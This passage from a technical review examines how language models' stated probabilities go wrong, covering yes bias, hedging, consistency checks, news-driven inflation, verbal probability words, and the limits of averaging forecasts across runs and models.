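Jev's forecasts averaged 38.0% for single labels. For the opposites, they averaged 67.4% when the question used "not" and 62.4% when the question named the other two labels. The pairs sum to 105% with "not", which looks like a yes bias, but naming the other two labels brings the sum to 100.4% and removes that apparent bias. The averages of 38.0% and 62.4% are each about 4 or 5 points too close to 50%, which is consistent with hedging. Support theory does not explain the difference between the two wordings, since it predicts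 a higher probability when the question names the alternatives.

### Before and after post-training

*OptimismBench* also compares 11 base models, trained only to predict text, with the chat models that developers made from them by post-training.

| Model | Base score | Chat score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
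| Qwen3 8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

Post-training moved all five Qwen models towards "no" and all four Llama models towards "yes". This suggests that it does more than teach models to be agreeable, which should have moved both families towards "yes". Cho and Koshiyama suggest that Qwen's developers rewarded truthfulness more and Llama's rewarded helpfulness more, but they have not tested this.

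Post-training reduced the bias in three of the five Qwen models, although they write that it did so in all five. The 1.7B model's bias moved further from zero, and the 4B model went from almost perfect coherence to −15.5.

The contrast between the families is clear, but it is little more than two observations, because models in one family share much of their training. Some of the base models' scores are also weak evidence, because base models often fail to answer in the required format. The two larger Llama base models gave usable answers about 60% of the time, and the Mistral base model did so 11% of the time. Complement pairs cannot detect hedging, so the comparison also doesn't show whether RLHF causes it, as Alur and colleagues suspect.

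### One-word answers

An older line of research asks models for "yes" or "no" instead of a probability. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, adapted survey questions known to produce acquiescence in people and found no consistent pattern in nine models. Their 176-question test of acquiescence reworded neutral questions to begin with phrases such as "wouldn't you say", and a "yes" to such a question is sometimes ambiguous.

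*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* tested five models on 37,975 question variants in three languages. The questions were about legal texts, such as whether a contract clause was valid or void. Each came in a neutral form offering both options, a plain yes/no form, and forms asking whether the model agreed or disagreed that the clause was valid. In English, models chose the second option ("void", or "no" in the yes/no form) 31% to 203% more often in the yes/no form than in the neutral form. GPT-4o, for example, chose it 1,265 times out of 3,394 in the neutral form and 2,145 times in the yes/no form. The results in German and Polish showed no clear pattern. The study concludes that models answering in English lean towards the word "no", even when "no" means agreement.

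The published counts do not support the last part of that conclusion. When the question is "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", "no" means that the clause is valid. GPT-4o chose the first option 2,129 times in the neutral form, so if it were consistent it would have said "no" 2,129 times, but GPT-4o said "no" 1,476 times. The study counts this as an increase because it compares 1,476 with the 1,265 neutral answers for the opposite option. All five models said "no" to the "disagree" question less often than their own neutral answers implied.

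The "agree" and "disagree" questions form a complement pair, so their shares of "yes" answers should sum to 100%. In English, the sum is between 120% and 130% for four models and 98% for GPT-4o. In Polish, it is above 100% for all five models. By this measure, most models leaned towards "yes". In English, every yes/no wording moved answers towards the second option, which is closer to a tendency to reject the statement than to a preference for the word "no".

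*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on 14,320 short logic problems about words such as "probably" and "might". In one problem, Savir is probably going to be at a party, and the model must say whether it is true that he might be there. In another, it must say whether this is false. The benchmark's bias score is a model's accuracy when "yes" is correct minus its accuracy when "no" is correct. Because each inference appears in both a plain and a negated form, the score also equals the sum of the "yes" rates for the two forms minus 100%, apart from a few unclear answers.

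Fifteen models leaned towards "yes" and 14 towards "no", with scores from +84 points for Qwen3 0.6B to −66 for Google's small Gemma 4 E2B. The form of the negation had a large effect on some models. When Hasan and colleagues replaced "incorrect" or "invalid" with "not correct" or "not valid", Claude Sonnet 4.6's share of "yes" answers rose from 24% to 85%, although the questions had the same meaning. This may be because a question beginning "Is it not correct that" can sound like a request for agreement.

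### Why the two leans differ

Eleven models appear both in this benchmark and in *OptimismBench*. Their scores can be compared because both measure how far the sum of a model's probabilities for a question and its opposite exceeds 100%.

| Model | Stated probabilities | One-word answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | +13 | −34 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +6 | −32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −8 | +10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +22 | +3 |
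| Llama 3.2 3B | +19 | −51 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +1 | −20 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0 | −17 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0 | −39 |
| Qwen3 8B | +2 | +28 |
| Qwen3 4B | −16 | −57 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −21 | +53 |

Three of the eleven models have almost no lean toward yes or no in their stated probabilities. Of the other eight, five lean toward yes in one test and toward no in the other, so a model's one-word answers are a poor guide to its stated probabilities. But the tests also differ in subject, and Hasan and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could.

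Li, He and Li removed those differences by asking one model, Qwen3.8-27B, the same 480 pairs of questions about labels in two ways. When they read off the probability that its next word would be "yes", the two probabilities in each pair summed to 74% on average. When they asked the model to write down a probability, the average sum was 105%. In 196 pairs, the model's next-word answer was "no" to both a statement and its negation. A correction fitted to the next-word answers would have raised every forecast, although the written probabilities were already slightly too high.

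One reason for the mismatch is that a one-word answer depends on the word itself and on where the prompt prints it. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, measured these two effects separately by giving ten recent models moral dilemmas. Huang asked each model whether it approved of an action and, separately, whether it opposed it. Consistent answers would give "yes" shares that sum to 100%, but for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off they summed to only about 9%. By also varying the order of the options, Huang traced 70 points of the 91-point shortfall to a preference for "no" over "yes" and the other 21 to a preference for the option printed last. With neutral labels such as A and B, the model showed no clear preference for approving or opposing. A request for a number between 0 and 100 contains neither word and lists no options, so these effects have no obvious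 way to influence the answer. When the same models rated how acceptable an action was on a numerical scale, their answers varied far less between equivalent wordings.

Forcing a yes-or-no choice also magnifies small biases. Suppose an event warrants 45% and its opposite 55%, and a model shifts both forecasts toward yes by 0.3 in log-odds. It states about 52.5% and 62.3%, which sum to about 115%. If it has to answer in one word, it says "yes" to both, and the total is 200% if each "yes" counts as 100%. Magnification can explain why the bias would be larger in one-word answers than in stated probabilities, but not why the two biases would run in opposite directions.

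A bias towards affirming a claim, however the answers are worded, could also affect stated probabilities. Huang found such a bias in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The model's "yes" shares for a question and its opposite summed to 92%, close to the unbiased 100%, but when the answers had neutral labels it favoured the affirmative verdict by 42 points. A bias against the word "yes" may have hidden this effect in the ordinary yes/no test.

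Even when models answer with numbers, the direction of their bias depends on whether the number is a probability or the strength of a recommendation. In a smaller test with seven models and ten scenarios, Cho and Koshiyama asked each model to rate, from 0 to 100, how strongly it would recommend an action and, separately, the alternative. Six models scored below zero, although all seven had scored above zero when they stated probabilities. Llama 3.3 70B went from +13 to −70, which means its two ratings added up to only about 30.

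## Changes of wording, context and news

Coherent probabilities obey many rules, including the rule that the probabilities of an event and its complement sum to 1. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested ten such rules on models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-mini. They took questions from forecasting sites and news articles, used GPT-4o to write logically related ones, and asked the model each question separately.

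In the table, P, Q and R are events. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for the site questions and the second for the news questions. The last column is the correlation, across models and prompts, between the size of the violations and the Brier score.

| Check | Rule for coherent forecasts | o1-mini's failures | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | P and not-P sum to 100% | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |
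| Paraphrase | Two wordings of P get the same forecast | 56%, 53% | 0.57, 0.13 |
| Consequence | If P implies Q, P gets no more than Q | 27%, 18% | 0.51, 0.21 |
| And | (P and Q) is no more than either alone, and at least P + Q − 100% | 24%, 23% | 0.68, 0.54 |
| Or | (P or Q) is at least either alone, and no more than P + Q | 48%, 48% | 0.14, −0.24 |
| And-or | P + Q = (P and Q) + (P or Q) | 65%, 57% | 0.20, 0.02 |
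| But | (P or Q) = P + (Q but not P) | 60%, 63% | 0.20, 0.63 |
| Conditional | (P and Q) = P × (Q if P) | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |
| Double conditional | (P, Q and R) = P × (Q if P) × (R if P and Q) | 30%, 54% | 0.78, 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P = (P if Q) × Q + (P if not Q) × (not Q) | 47%, 45% | 0.20, −0.11 |

To compare violations of different rules, Paleka and colleagues measure each one by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's forecasts. The forecasts serve as a bookmaker's opening prices, which the trader may change. If the trader moves an outcome's price from a to b and that outcome occurs, the bookmaker pays the trader the natural logarithm of b/a in dollars. The trader loses money if b is less than a.

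Suppose a model gives 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. The trader moves the prices to about 45% and 55%. If the event happens, the trader loses 10.6 cents on the first question and gains 11.7 on the second. If it does not happen, the trader gains 9.6 cents on the first and loses 8.6 on the second. The profit is about one cent either way, which is the level of certain profit at which Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed. When the two forecasts miss a total of 100% by the same 10 points, the profit is larger near the ends of the scale. Forecasts of 89% and 1% would give the trader 5.7 cents.

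By this standard, a model fails the paraphrase check if it gives 50% for one wording and 60% for another, or 5% and a little over 10%. Some of o1-mini's failures must be due to chance, because a model can give different answers to the same wording on different runs.

### Does consistency indicate accuracy?

Across all ten checks combined, larger violations went with worse Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.62 on the site questions and 0.49 on the news questions. The correlations were 0.85 and 0.66 for a second measure, which counts how many standard deviations the forecasts are from coherence. Some of this relationship arises because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores. Among the 15 newer models that Andrews and Sarkar tested on stock returns, the rankings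 by coherence and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.91, although the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

The conditional check predicted accuracy best, perhaps because hedging does not help a model pass it. As Paleka and colleagues point out, a forecaster who always says 50% passes the opposite, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks but fails the conditional check, which would require 25% for "P and Q" (50% for P times 50% for Q given P).

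A milder hedger fails this test too. If the evidence supports 80% for P and 80% for Q once P has happened, it supports 64% for both together. A hedger with the slope of 0.6 from the earlier worked example states 70%, 70% and 59%, but 70% of 70% is only 49%. A yes bias produces the opposite error, making the stated probability for "P and Q" lower than the product. The direction of the error could therefore help distinguish the two biases without outcome data, but the published results give only its size.

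The trader's new prices are coherent, so they can replace the original forecasts. For an event and its opposite, the log odds of the event's new price are the average of the log odds from its own forecast and those implied by the forecast for its opposite. This averaging exactly cancels a constant yes bias but does not change hedging. Paleka and colleagues tried replacing forecasts this way with GPT-4o mini. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks used to adjust them, but not reliably more consistent on other checks or reliably more accurate.

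Later results are slightly more favourable. Yuan, Alur and colleagues found in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) that a forecaster using GPT-5.1 and news search still gave inconsistent answers to related questions. Adjusting its forecasts to make them consistent improved the Brier score by 2.8%. A second model, trained to reconcile related forecasts, improved it by 9.3%, but by only 2.7% when it could not see the reasoning behind them, so most of the gain came from the reasoning rather than from consistency itself. Training for accuracy can also improve consistency. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites an experiment in which training a model on the outcomes of forecasts reduced its violations of Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks, although it was not trained to be consistent.

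*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), however, reports excellent consistency scores for most models on mutually exclusive or nested outcomes of one event, such as Bitcoin ending the year above $200,000 or above $220,000. Consistency is much easier when a model sees all the outcomes together, as gpt-oss-120b's results on the stock questions showed.

### Asking for a story

Some researchers have suggested that asking a model for fiction can elicit knowledge that a direct question does not. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested this on 334 Metaculus questions from July to September 2024 and another 130 from the following months. Twelve models received summaries of the same news articles under two prompts. One asked directly for a probability, and the other asked for a script in which the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock, described as never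 wrong, discuss the question on the day it resolved. Lu ran each prompt five times and scored the median.

| Model | Direct, main set | Story, main set | Direct, later set | Story, later set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 | 0.138 | 0.154 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 | 0.158 | 0.169 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.181 | 0.235 | 0.180 | 0.269 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.180 | 0.269 | 0.184 | 0.268 |
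| Qwen3-235B | 0.192 | 0.187 | 0.193 | 0.190 |

The story prompt worsened Brier scores for 11 of the 12 models on the main set and for 10 on the later set. The later set is the more reliable test because Lu collected its articles on the day each question opened. o3's score worsened much less there than on the main set, while Claude 3.6 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 scored worse than a constant forecast of 50%.

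The prompt also changed the kind of error. With the direct prompt, the models were typically overconfident, especially about events they considered likely. With the story prompt, both Claude Sonnet models gave about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time. Lu calls this underconfidence, but a slope below 1, which pulls forecasts towards 50%, would still leave these events above 50%. A lean towards "no" could account for the rest. Either way, a correction fitted to the direct forecasts would have been wrong for the story forecasts, even though the model, questions and news were the same.

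Much smaller changes can also affect forecasts. Andrews and Sarkar added short notes to their stock questions, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70%. Most of the notes made gpt-oss-120b's forecasts significantly less coherent. The largest effects came from a note expressing optimism and one in which the user said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. Irrelevant details increased incoherence up to tenfold, though from a very low baseline.

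The same note accompanied questions about an event and its opposite, so a note suggesting 70% could raise both answers. They would then sum to more than 100%, as if the model had a yes bias. A note suggesting 30% could have the reverse effect. Andrews and Sarkar's measure is unsigned, so it cannot show whether this happened. In *Framing QA*, which tested nine open models, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) found that assumptions built into a question can also change answers on matters of fact.

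### One added sentence

Some additions to a scenario should change the forecast. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama added one favourable or unfavourable sentence to a scenario, for example that a startup's founder has ten years of industry experience or has never run a startup. Favourable sentences raised estimates by 13 to 15 points on average, and unfavourable ones lowered them by 7 to 10. The gap between estimates with the favourable and unfavourable sentences was 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

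Experience is evidence about a founder's prospects, so the estimates for experienced and novice founders should differ. If the estimates lie around 50%, a 20.5-point difference makes the experienced founder's odds of success 2.3 times the novice's, and a 25.8-point difference makes them 2.9 times the novice's. Judging whether those ratios are too large would require data on how often each kind of founder succeeds, which the invented scenarios lack.

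The larger movement in the favourable direction is not necessarily an error either. If every founder had one of these two backgrounds, the estimate without the sentence should be an average of the two estimates with it, weighted by the share of founders with each background. A rise of 14 points and a fall of 8.5 would be consistent if 38% of founders had the experience.

Cho and Koshiyama also presented evidence in four steps that all pointed the same way, so the probability should have moved steadily up or down. Across five models, between 27% and 47% of the tests contained a reversal. Random variation between answers could cause some of these reversals, particularly where a step adds little evidence. Rewording without new information had less effect. Changing "a person is considering" to "you are considering" or "your friend is considering" altered the scores of the two models tested by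 less than 2 points.

### News that raises every forecast

In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) measured how news affects the forecasts of small open models. They used 500 resolved ForecastBench questions from prediction platforms, of which only 15% had resolved yes. For each question, the system searched 17.4 million archived articles for coverage from the preceding 60 days, kept the most relevant results, summarised them and took the median of five forecasts. To prevent leaks, they dated each article by when a web crawler had collected it rather than by the date printed on it.

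| Model | News | Mean forecast | Brier score | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | No | 33% | 0.159 | 0.707 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Yes | 49% | 0.250 | 0.722 |
| Hermes 3 8B | No | 42% | 0.192 | 0.719 |
| Hermes 3 8B | Yes | 48% | 0.226 | 0.750 |

The ranking score is the chance that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that did not. News improved it slightly for both models, so the articles contained useful information. But the Brier scores became worse because the forecasts rose whether or not the event happened. Subtracting the average excess from every Qwen forecast would have given Brier scores of about 0.127 without news and 0.134 with it, so the higher average caused nearly all of the worsening.

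Hedging alone cannot explain that rise. Lu and Zhang also sorted the forecasts into groups and measured the average absolute gap between forecasts and outcomes, which was 34 points for Qwen with news. In that condition the mean forecast was 49% and 15% of the events happened, a difference that is also 34 points. The two figures can match only if forecasts were too high in practically every group, whereas hedging would have made forecasts above 50% too low.

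The mean forecast also increased with the number of relevant articles, from 20% when the search found none to 46% when it found three to five. This is weaker evidence because Lu and Zhang did not choose how much coverage each question received, and heavily covered events may differ from the rest. In another run, they added five articles to every question, each written by a language model to give equal weight to developments pointing towards yes and no. These balanced articles raised the mean forecast by another 3 to 7 points, depending on the model and prompt, and worsened all the Brier scores. Qwen's mean forecast with the ordinary prompt rose from 49% to about 53%, which a pull towards 50% would not explain.

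Most of the study concerns articles fabricated to mislead a forecaster. These moved the forecasts further, in either direction. Genuine coverage, such as a report that Ukraine's president had sent Donald Trump a letter of apology, also misled the models. When the system instead made a separate forecast from each article, plus one with no article, and took the median, Qwen's Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.222, so the accumulation of articles was part of the problem.

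These models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and stronger models may handle news better. Search greatly improved the forecasts of the o3-based system that Alur and colleagues ran on open markets.

### How the choice of news creates a yes bias

A model can lean towards yes after reading the news even if it has no tendency to agree with questions. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening, and a newspaper reports it as a possibility in 90% of the cases where it later happens and in 60% of the cases where it does not. Such a report multiplies the odds by 1.5 (90/60), raising the probability from 10% to 14%. A model that does not account for how often newspapers discuss things that never happen will raise the probability much further.

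A model can make a second error by treating repeated reports as independent evidence. If five outlets carry the same report, the forecast should still be 14%, but multiplying the odds by 1.5 for each outlet raises it to 46%. Newspapers rarely report that a government has not fallen, so a search seldom returns reports that would lower the forecast.

Complement pairs may not reveal this bias. If the model reads the same five reports when asked whether the event will not happen, it can answer 54%, and the pair still sums to 100%. The sum will exceed 100% if the search terms follow the wording of the question, so that the search for each version returns articles favoring a yes answer. Giving both versions the same articles would show how much of an apparent yes bias comes from the search.

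Larger models make similar mistakes. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2025) gave GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 150 questions from 2025, both without news and with up to ten news excerpts per question. One question was whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. Without news, a model answered no with 85% confidence. After reading headlines describing such an increase as likely, it answered yes with 65% confidence, but the tariffs did not reach that level.

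The effect of news varied by topic. Averaged over the four models, accuracy (the share of correct yes/no answers) rose with news from 47% to 59% on finance questions but fell from 63% to 49% on entertainment, though each topic had only 25 questions. The study's Brier scores are unusable for at least GPT-4.1. Without news, that model answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly, so its score could not have been above 0.34 if each stated probability was on the same side of 50% as its answer, but the paper reports 0.40. Most likely, the study scored high confidence in "no" as a high probability of yes.

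### Probabilities expressed in words

News reports and their summaries often use words such as "unlikely" instead of numbers. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put a number from 0 to 100 on each of 11 expressions, ten times each, and compared the answers with averages from 20 earlier studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did but tended to give them higher numbers than people did, except for fixed points such as "impossible", "even chance" and "certain".

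The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. Some people take the word to mean a chance near zero, and others a chance near 50%. If a journalist uses it in the weaker sense to describe a deal, a model that reads it as 51% will overestimate the chance of the deal. When a model writes "unlikely", people will tend to infer a lower probability than the model attaches to the word.

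Describing the opposite event instead does not fully avoid the problem. The numbers people gave for "likely" and "unlikely" summed to 85 rather than 100, and the models' numbers summed to about 96. Someone told that an event is unlikely may therefore estimate its probability differently from someone told that its opposite is likely.

Petridis and colleagues also had each model choose a word for a given probability and later convert that word back into a number without seeing the original. The average error was 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, but 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 27 for Mistral 7B. Always answering 50 would give an average error of about 25.

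A small vocabulary inevitably loses some information. GPT-5.4 returned only nine different numbers in 150 trials. When one model summarises evidence in words for another, it could easily use the same phrase for forecasts of 0.5% and 3%, even though the odds differ by a factor of about six.

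## Averaging forecasts: which biases remain

Models give somewhat different answers when someone repeats a question, so a common remedy is to ask several times and average. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, split the error of each answer into three parts:

error = overall bias + bias on this question + random error of this run.

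The overall bias affects every question, and the bias on a question affects every run of the model on it. Averaging leaves both as they were, because only the random errors cancel. If A is the variance of the question biases and B the variance of the random errors, an average of N runs has an expected squared error of

(overall bias)² + A + B/N.

Suppose the right forecast for an event is 30%, but a model's forecasts scatter around 45%. Three runs might give 35%, 45% and 55%. The average of many runs will settle near 45%, which is still 15 percentage points too high.

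Fortuna and Bertalanič measured these parts on questions with numerical answers that people can only estimate. They collected 2.5 million answers to 529 questions from 15 small and medium-sized open models. In the median model, the bias on each question made up 91% of the variance in error, so averaging thirty runs reduced the typical error by only 1.7%. If the runs had been unbiased on each question, averaging would have reduced it by at least 74%. All the models also overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. This pull towards the middle resembles hedging, and averaging cannot remove it. When copies of a model saw each other's answers and revised their own, their spread fell by 93%, but their shared error stayed the same.

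Probability forecasts seem to contain more random error. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) sampled five forecasts from gpt-oss-120b for each of 965 questions, giving the model summaries of the news. Taking the median of the five improved the Brier score from 0.186 to 0.179 and the ranking score, the same measure as in the earlier news experiment, from 0.725 to 0.742. But miscalibration, measured as the average gap between forecasts and observed frequencies, fell only from 11.0 to 10.7 points.

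### Three models with similar errors

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested whether biases cancel between models from different companies, using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The models had no news search and gave one probability per question. Spiro subtracted the outcome (1 or 0) from each forecast and correlated these errors for each pair of models. The correlations were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, with a mean of 0.77.

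If k models have equal error variances and every pair has the correlation r, then

variance of the average's error = variance of one model's error × (1 + (k − 1)r)/k.

With three models and r = 0.77, the last factor is 0.85, so averaging cuts the variance by about 15%. As k grows, the factor approaches r, so averaging more such models can't cut the variance by more than 23%. Averaging three of them reduces the variance as much as averaging 1.18 independent models would. Spiro gives 1.3, but the formula approaches that value only as k grows without limit.

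Averaging the three models' forecasts helps more than Spiro's description of them as "a single oracle with noise" suggests. Based on the published scores, biases and correlations, the average should have a Brier score of about 0.150, compared with 0.161 for Claude, the best of the three. This 7% improvement is similar to the one from applying a slope of √3 to o3's forecasts on ForecastBench.

The calculation covers only variance, but all three models' forecasts were also too high on average. GPT-4o's forecasts exceeded the share of yes outcomes by 12 percentage points, Claude's by 7 and Gemini's by 14. Averaging the three therefore leaves an excess of 11 points, and adding more models with the same average error would not reduce it. With 568 questions, chance can't explain the excess, although it may partly reflect a question set that mostly resolves no.

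Many of the questions had resolved before the models finished training. Spiro excluded the 27% on which all three models were right and nearly certain, because the answers had probably leaked into the training data. The mean correlation on the remaining questions was 0.78.

### How much of the correlation is luck

Even forecasters whose mistakes are unrelated will have correlated errors by this measure. Each error has two parts:

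forecast − outcome = (forecast − warranted probability) + (warranted probability − outcome).

Here the warranted probability is the one that all the available evidence supports. The second bracket does not contain the forecast, so it is the same for every forecaster. Suppose two people forecast the same coin tosses, and their answers scatter independently around 50% with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The toss contributes 0.25 to the variance of each person's error, and their own scatter contributes only 0.0225. Their errors therefore have a correlation of 0.92, even though their deviations from 50% are independent.

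The Metaculus crowd's Brier score of 0.084 on the same questions limits how much of Spiro's correlation such luck can explain. Apart from sampling error, unpredictable events can't have contributed more than that, or the crowd would have scored worse. The three models' errors had an average variance of 0.162, of which 0.125 was common to a pair of models. Subtracting 0.084 from both figures lowers the correlation from 0.77 to about 0.5. The correlation between the models' avoidable errors was therefore somewhere between those two values, so the models shared some mistakes and luck doesn't explain the whole correlation.

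Some of those mistakes probably came from information the models all lacked, since the crowd could follow the news and the models could not. Averaging does not remove those mistakes either. But the 23% limit looks less severe if we exclude the variance due to what no forecaster could have known. Averaging an unlimited number of such models would remove between 23% and 48% of the remaining variance.

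### Choosing models that disagree

The gain from averaging depends on how much the forecasts differ. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, use an exact identity for a single question:

squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance from the average.

If three models give 60%, 70% and 80% to an event that happens, their squared errors average 0.097. The average forecast, 70%, has a squared error of 0.090. The reduction of 0.007 equals the average squared distance of the three forecasts from 70%, so it depends on how much the forecasts differ. Biases that all the models share do not make the forecasts differ, so they add nothing to this reduction.

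Aitchison and colleagues tried every way of dividing five forecasts among five models, with at most three from each, on 113 Metaculus questions. The best team took two forecasts from a version of gpt-oss-120b trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4. Excluding Grok 4 reduced accuracy the most, although it was only the third most accurate model alone, because its forecasts differed most from those of the other leading models. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini made almost no difference. The researchers stress that the best team never relied on a single model, but the three-forecast limit made that impossible. They also picked the team using the same questions they scored it on, so the ranking of the models is more trustworthy than the size of the gains.

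*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,121 pairs of models on ForecastBench. The plain average beat both members in 66% of pairs. With weights fitted to half of the data and tested on the rest, the combination beat both members in 96% of pairs. Combining up to five models did not consistently improve on using two.

The fitted weights did not have to sum to 1, so they could also correct a bias. For example, weights of 0.4 and 0.4 turn two forecasts of 50% into 40%. A second method fitted weights to the log odds without adding a shift, so it could move forecasts toward or away from 50% but could not lower them all. Its combinations matched the best single model in their group for 7% of pairs, compared with 28% for weights on the probabilities. Forecasts that were too high overall would produce this difference. Peng and colleagues did not test that explanation,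 though they report that recalibrating individual models could not generally account for the gains. Their random split could also put related parts of one question on both sides, which would make the fitted weights look better than they are.

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, found the same advantage for fitted combinations of 15 models' forecasts on Manifold questions. A logistic regression trained on 160 older questions beat every individual model and all the plain averages on 94 newer ones. A small neural network did about as well, so a weighted sum was enough. Unlike plain averaging, both methods need resolved questions to train on.

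### Ten runs against other remedies

Yuan and colleagues compared averaging with other remedies on the same forecasts. They used 1,587 ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026. Of these, 243 came from prediction markets and 1,344 from data series, and the two groups have equal weight in every result.

For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a cluster of related questions. The cluster included the exact opposite of the original and a chain of nested events, such as a candidate winning by at least 1% and by at least 5%. Where possible, it also included a set of alternative outcomes of which exactly one had to happen. A language model screened the clusters, and a manual check of 150 approved clusters found no faulty ones. GPT-5.1 then answered every question separately and gave reasons, using a search restricted to news from before the question's release.

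The reconciler is a smaller open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which receives the questions, forecasts and reasons for a whole cluster. Yuan and colleagues trained it to predict whether each event would happen and used its relative probability of answering "yes" as the new forecast. Training weighted three penalties about equally: the Brier score on the original questions, incoherence within the cluster, and distance from GPT-5.1's forecasts. All the training questions resolved before March 2026.

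The table gives the scores of a single GPT-5.1 run and the percentage change under each remedy. Lower is better throughout.

| | Brier score | Error on opposites | Error on sets of outcomes | Error on nested events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, one run | 0.152 | 0.047 | 0.224 | 0.019 |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −76% | −21% | −53% |
| Stretching by √3 | +1.7% | +61% | −5% | +5% |
| Shrinking towards the cluster's mean | −0.9% | −15% | −1% | −24% |
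| Nearest coherent values | −2.8% | −100% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make its forecasts coherent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% | −100% |
| Trained reconciler | −9.3% | −89% | −90% | −83% |

Yuan and colleagues found that averaging ten runs reduces the error by 42% when they pool the opposites with the sets of outcomes, but the reduction differs greatly between the two.

The error on opposites, 0.047, is the squared gap between the pair's sum and 100%, averaged over pairs. Taking the square root gives a typical gap of about 22 points. The gap was larger for market questions (28 points) than for questions about data series (13). A minority of misread questions could produce much of this error. If GPT-5.1 answered 10% to both an event and its opposite, the squared gap would be 0.64, and about 7% of pairs like that would produce the whole error even if the other pairs had no gap. The forecasts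 for the opposites also had a worse Brier score (0.176) than the original forecasts, although both concerned the same events.

Squaring the gaps removes their direction, but the ten-run result still limits how large a yes bias could be. Averaging ten runs cuts the contribution of random error to a tenth. The error fell from 0.047 to 0.011, which implies that about 0.007 would remain however many runs were averaged. That corresponds to a persistent gap of 8 or 9 points, so a general yes bias can't have raised each forecast by much more than 4 points on average.

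The same calculation for the sets of outcomes gives a persistent gap of about 41 points. Most of the error recurs in every run, so averaging more runs would hardly reduce it. Hedging, yes bias and the tendency to overrate separately described parts could all contribute. Hedging alone is unlikely to explain the error, because stretching the forecasts by √3 should then have removed most of it, not 5%. In the earlier example of four equally strong candidates, a hedging forecaster gave each one 34%, for a total of 136%. Stretching those forecasts by √3 lowers the total to 96%.

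On its own, moving each cluster of forecasts to the nearest coherent values improved accuracy only slightly. When GPT-5.1 made the forecasts coherent itself, using the numbers and the rules but not the reasons, its Brier score got worse.

The reconciler had the best Brier score of the remedies in the table, but its lead over the ten-run average was not significant (p = 0.21). The two also need a similar number of forecasts, because a cluster contains about seven questions. When the coherence penalty was removed from training, the accuracy gain was still 9.7%. A version that saw ten runs of one question instead of a cluster of related questions gained 8.9%. The reconciler's accuracy therefore seems to come mostly from weighing several sets of reasons, and the coherence penalty mainly improves the sums.

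### Why stretching widened the gaps

If a model gives 70% to an event and 50% to its opposite, the probabilities sum to 120%. Their log odds are 0.85 and 0, which sum to 0.85, whereas a coherent pair's would sum to 0. Multiplying both log odds by √3 raises their sum to 1.47. The forecasts become 81% and 50%, which sum to 131%.

The same correction can narrow a gap when the forecasts are near 0% or 100%. Forecasts of 95% and 10% become 99.4% and 2.2%, so their sum falls from 105% to less than 102%. In Yuan and colleagues' test, however, the typical gap grew from about 22 points to 27.

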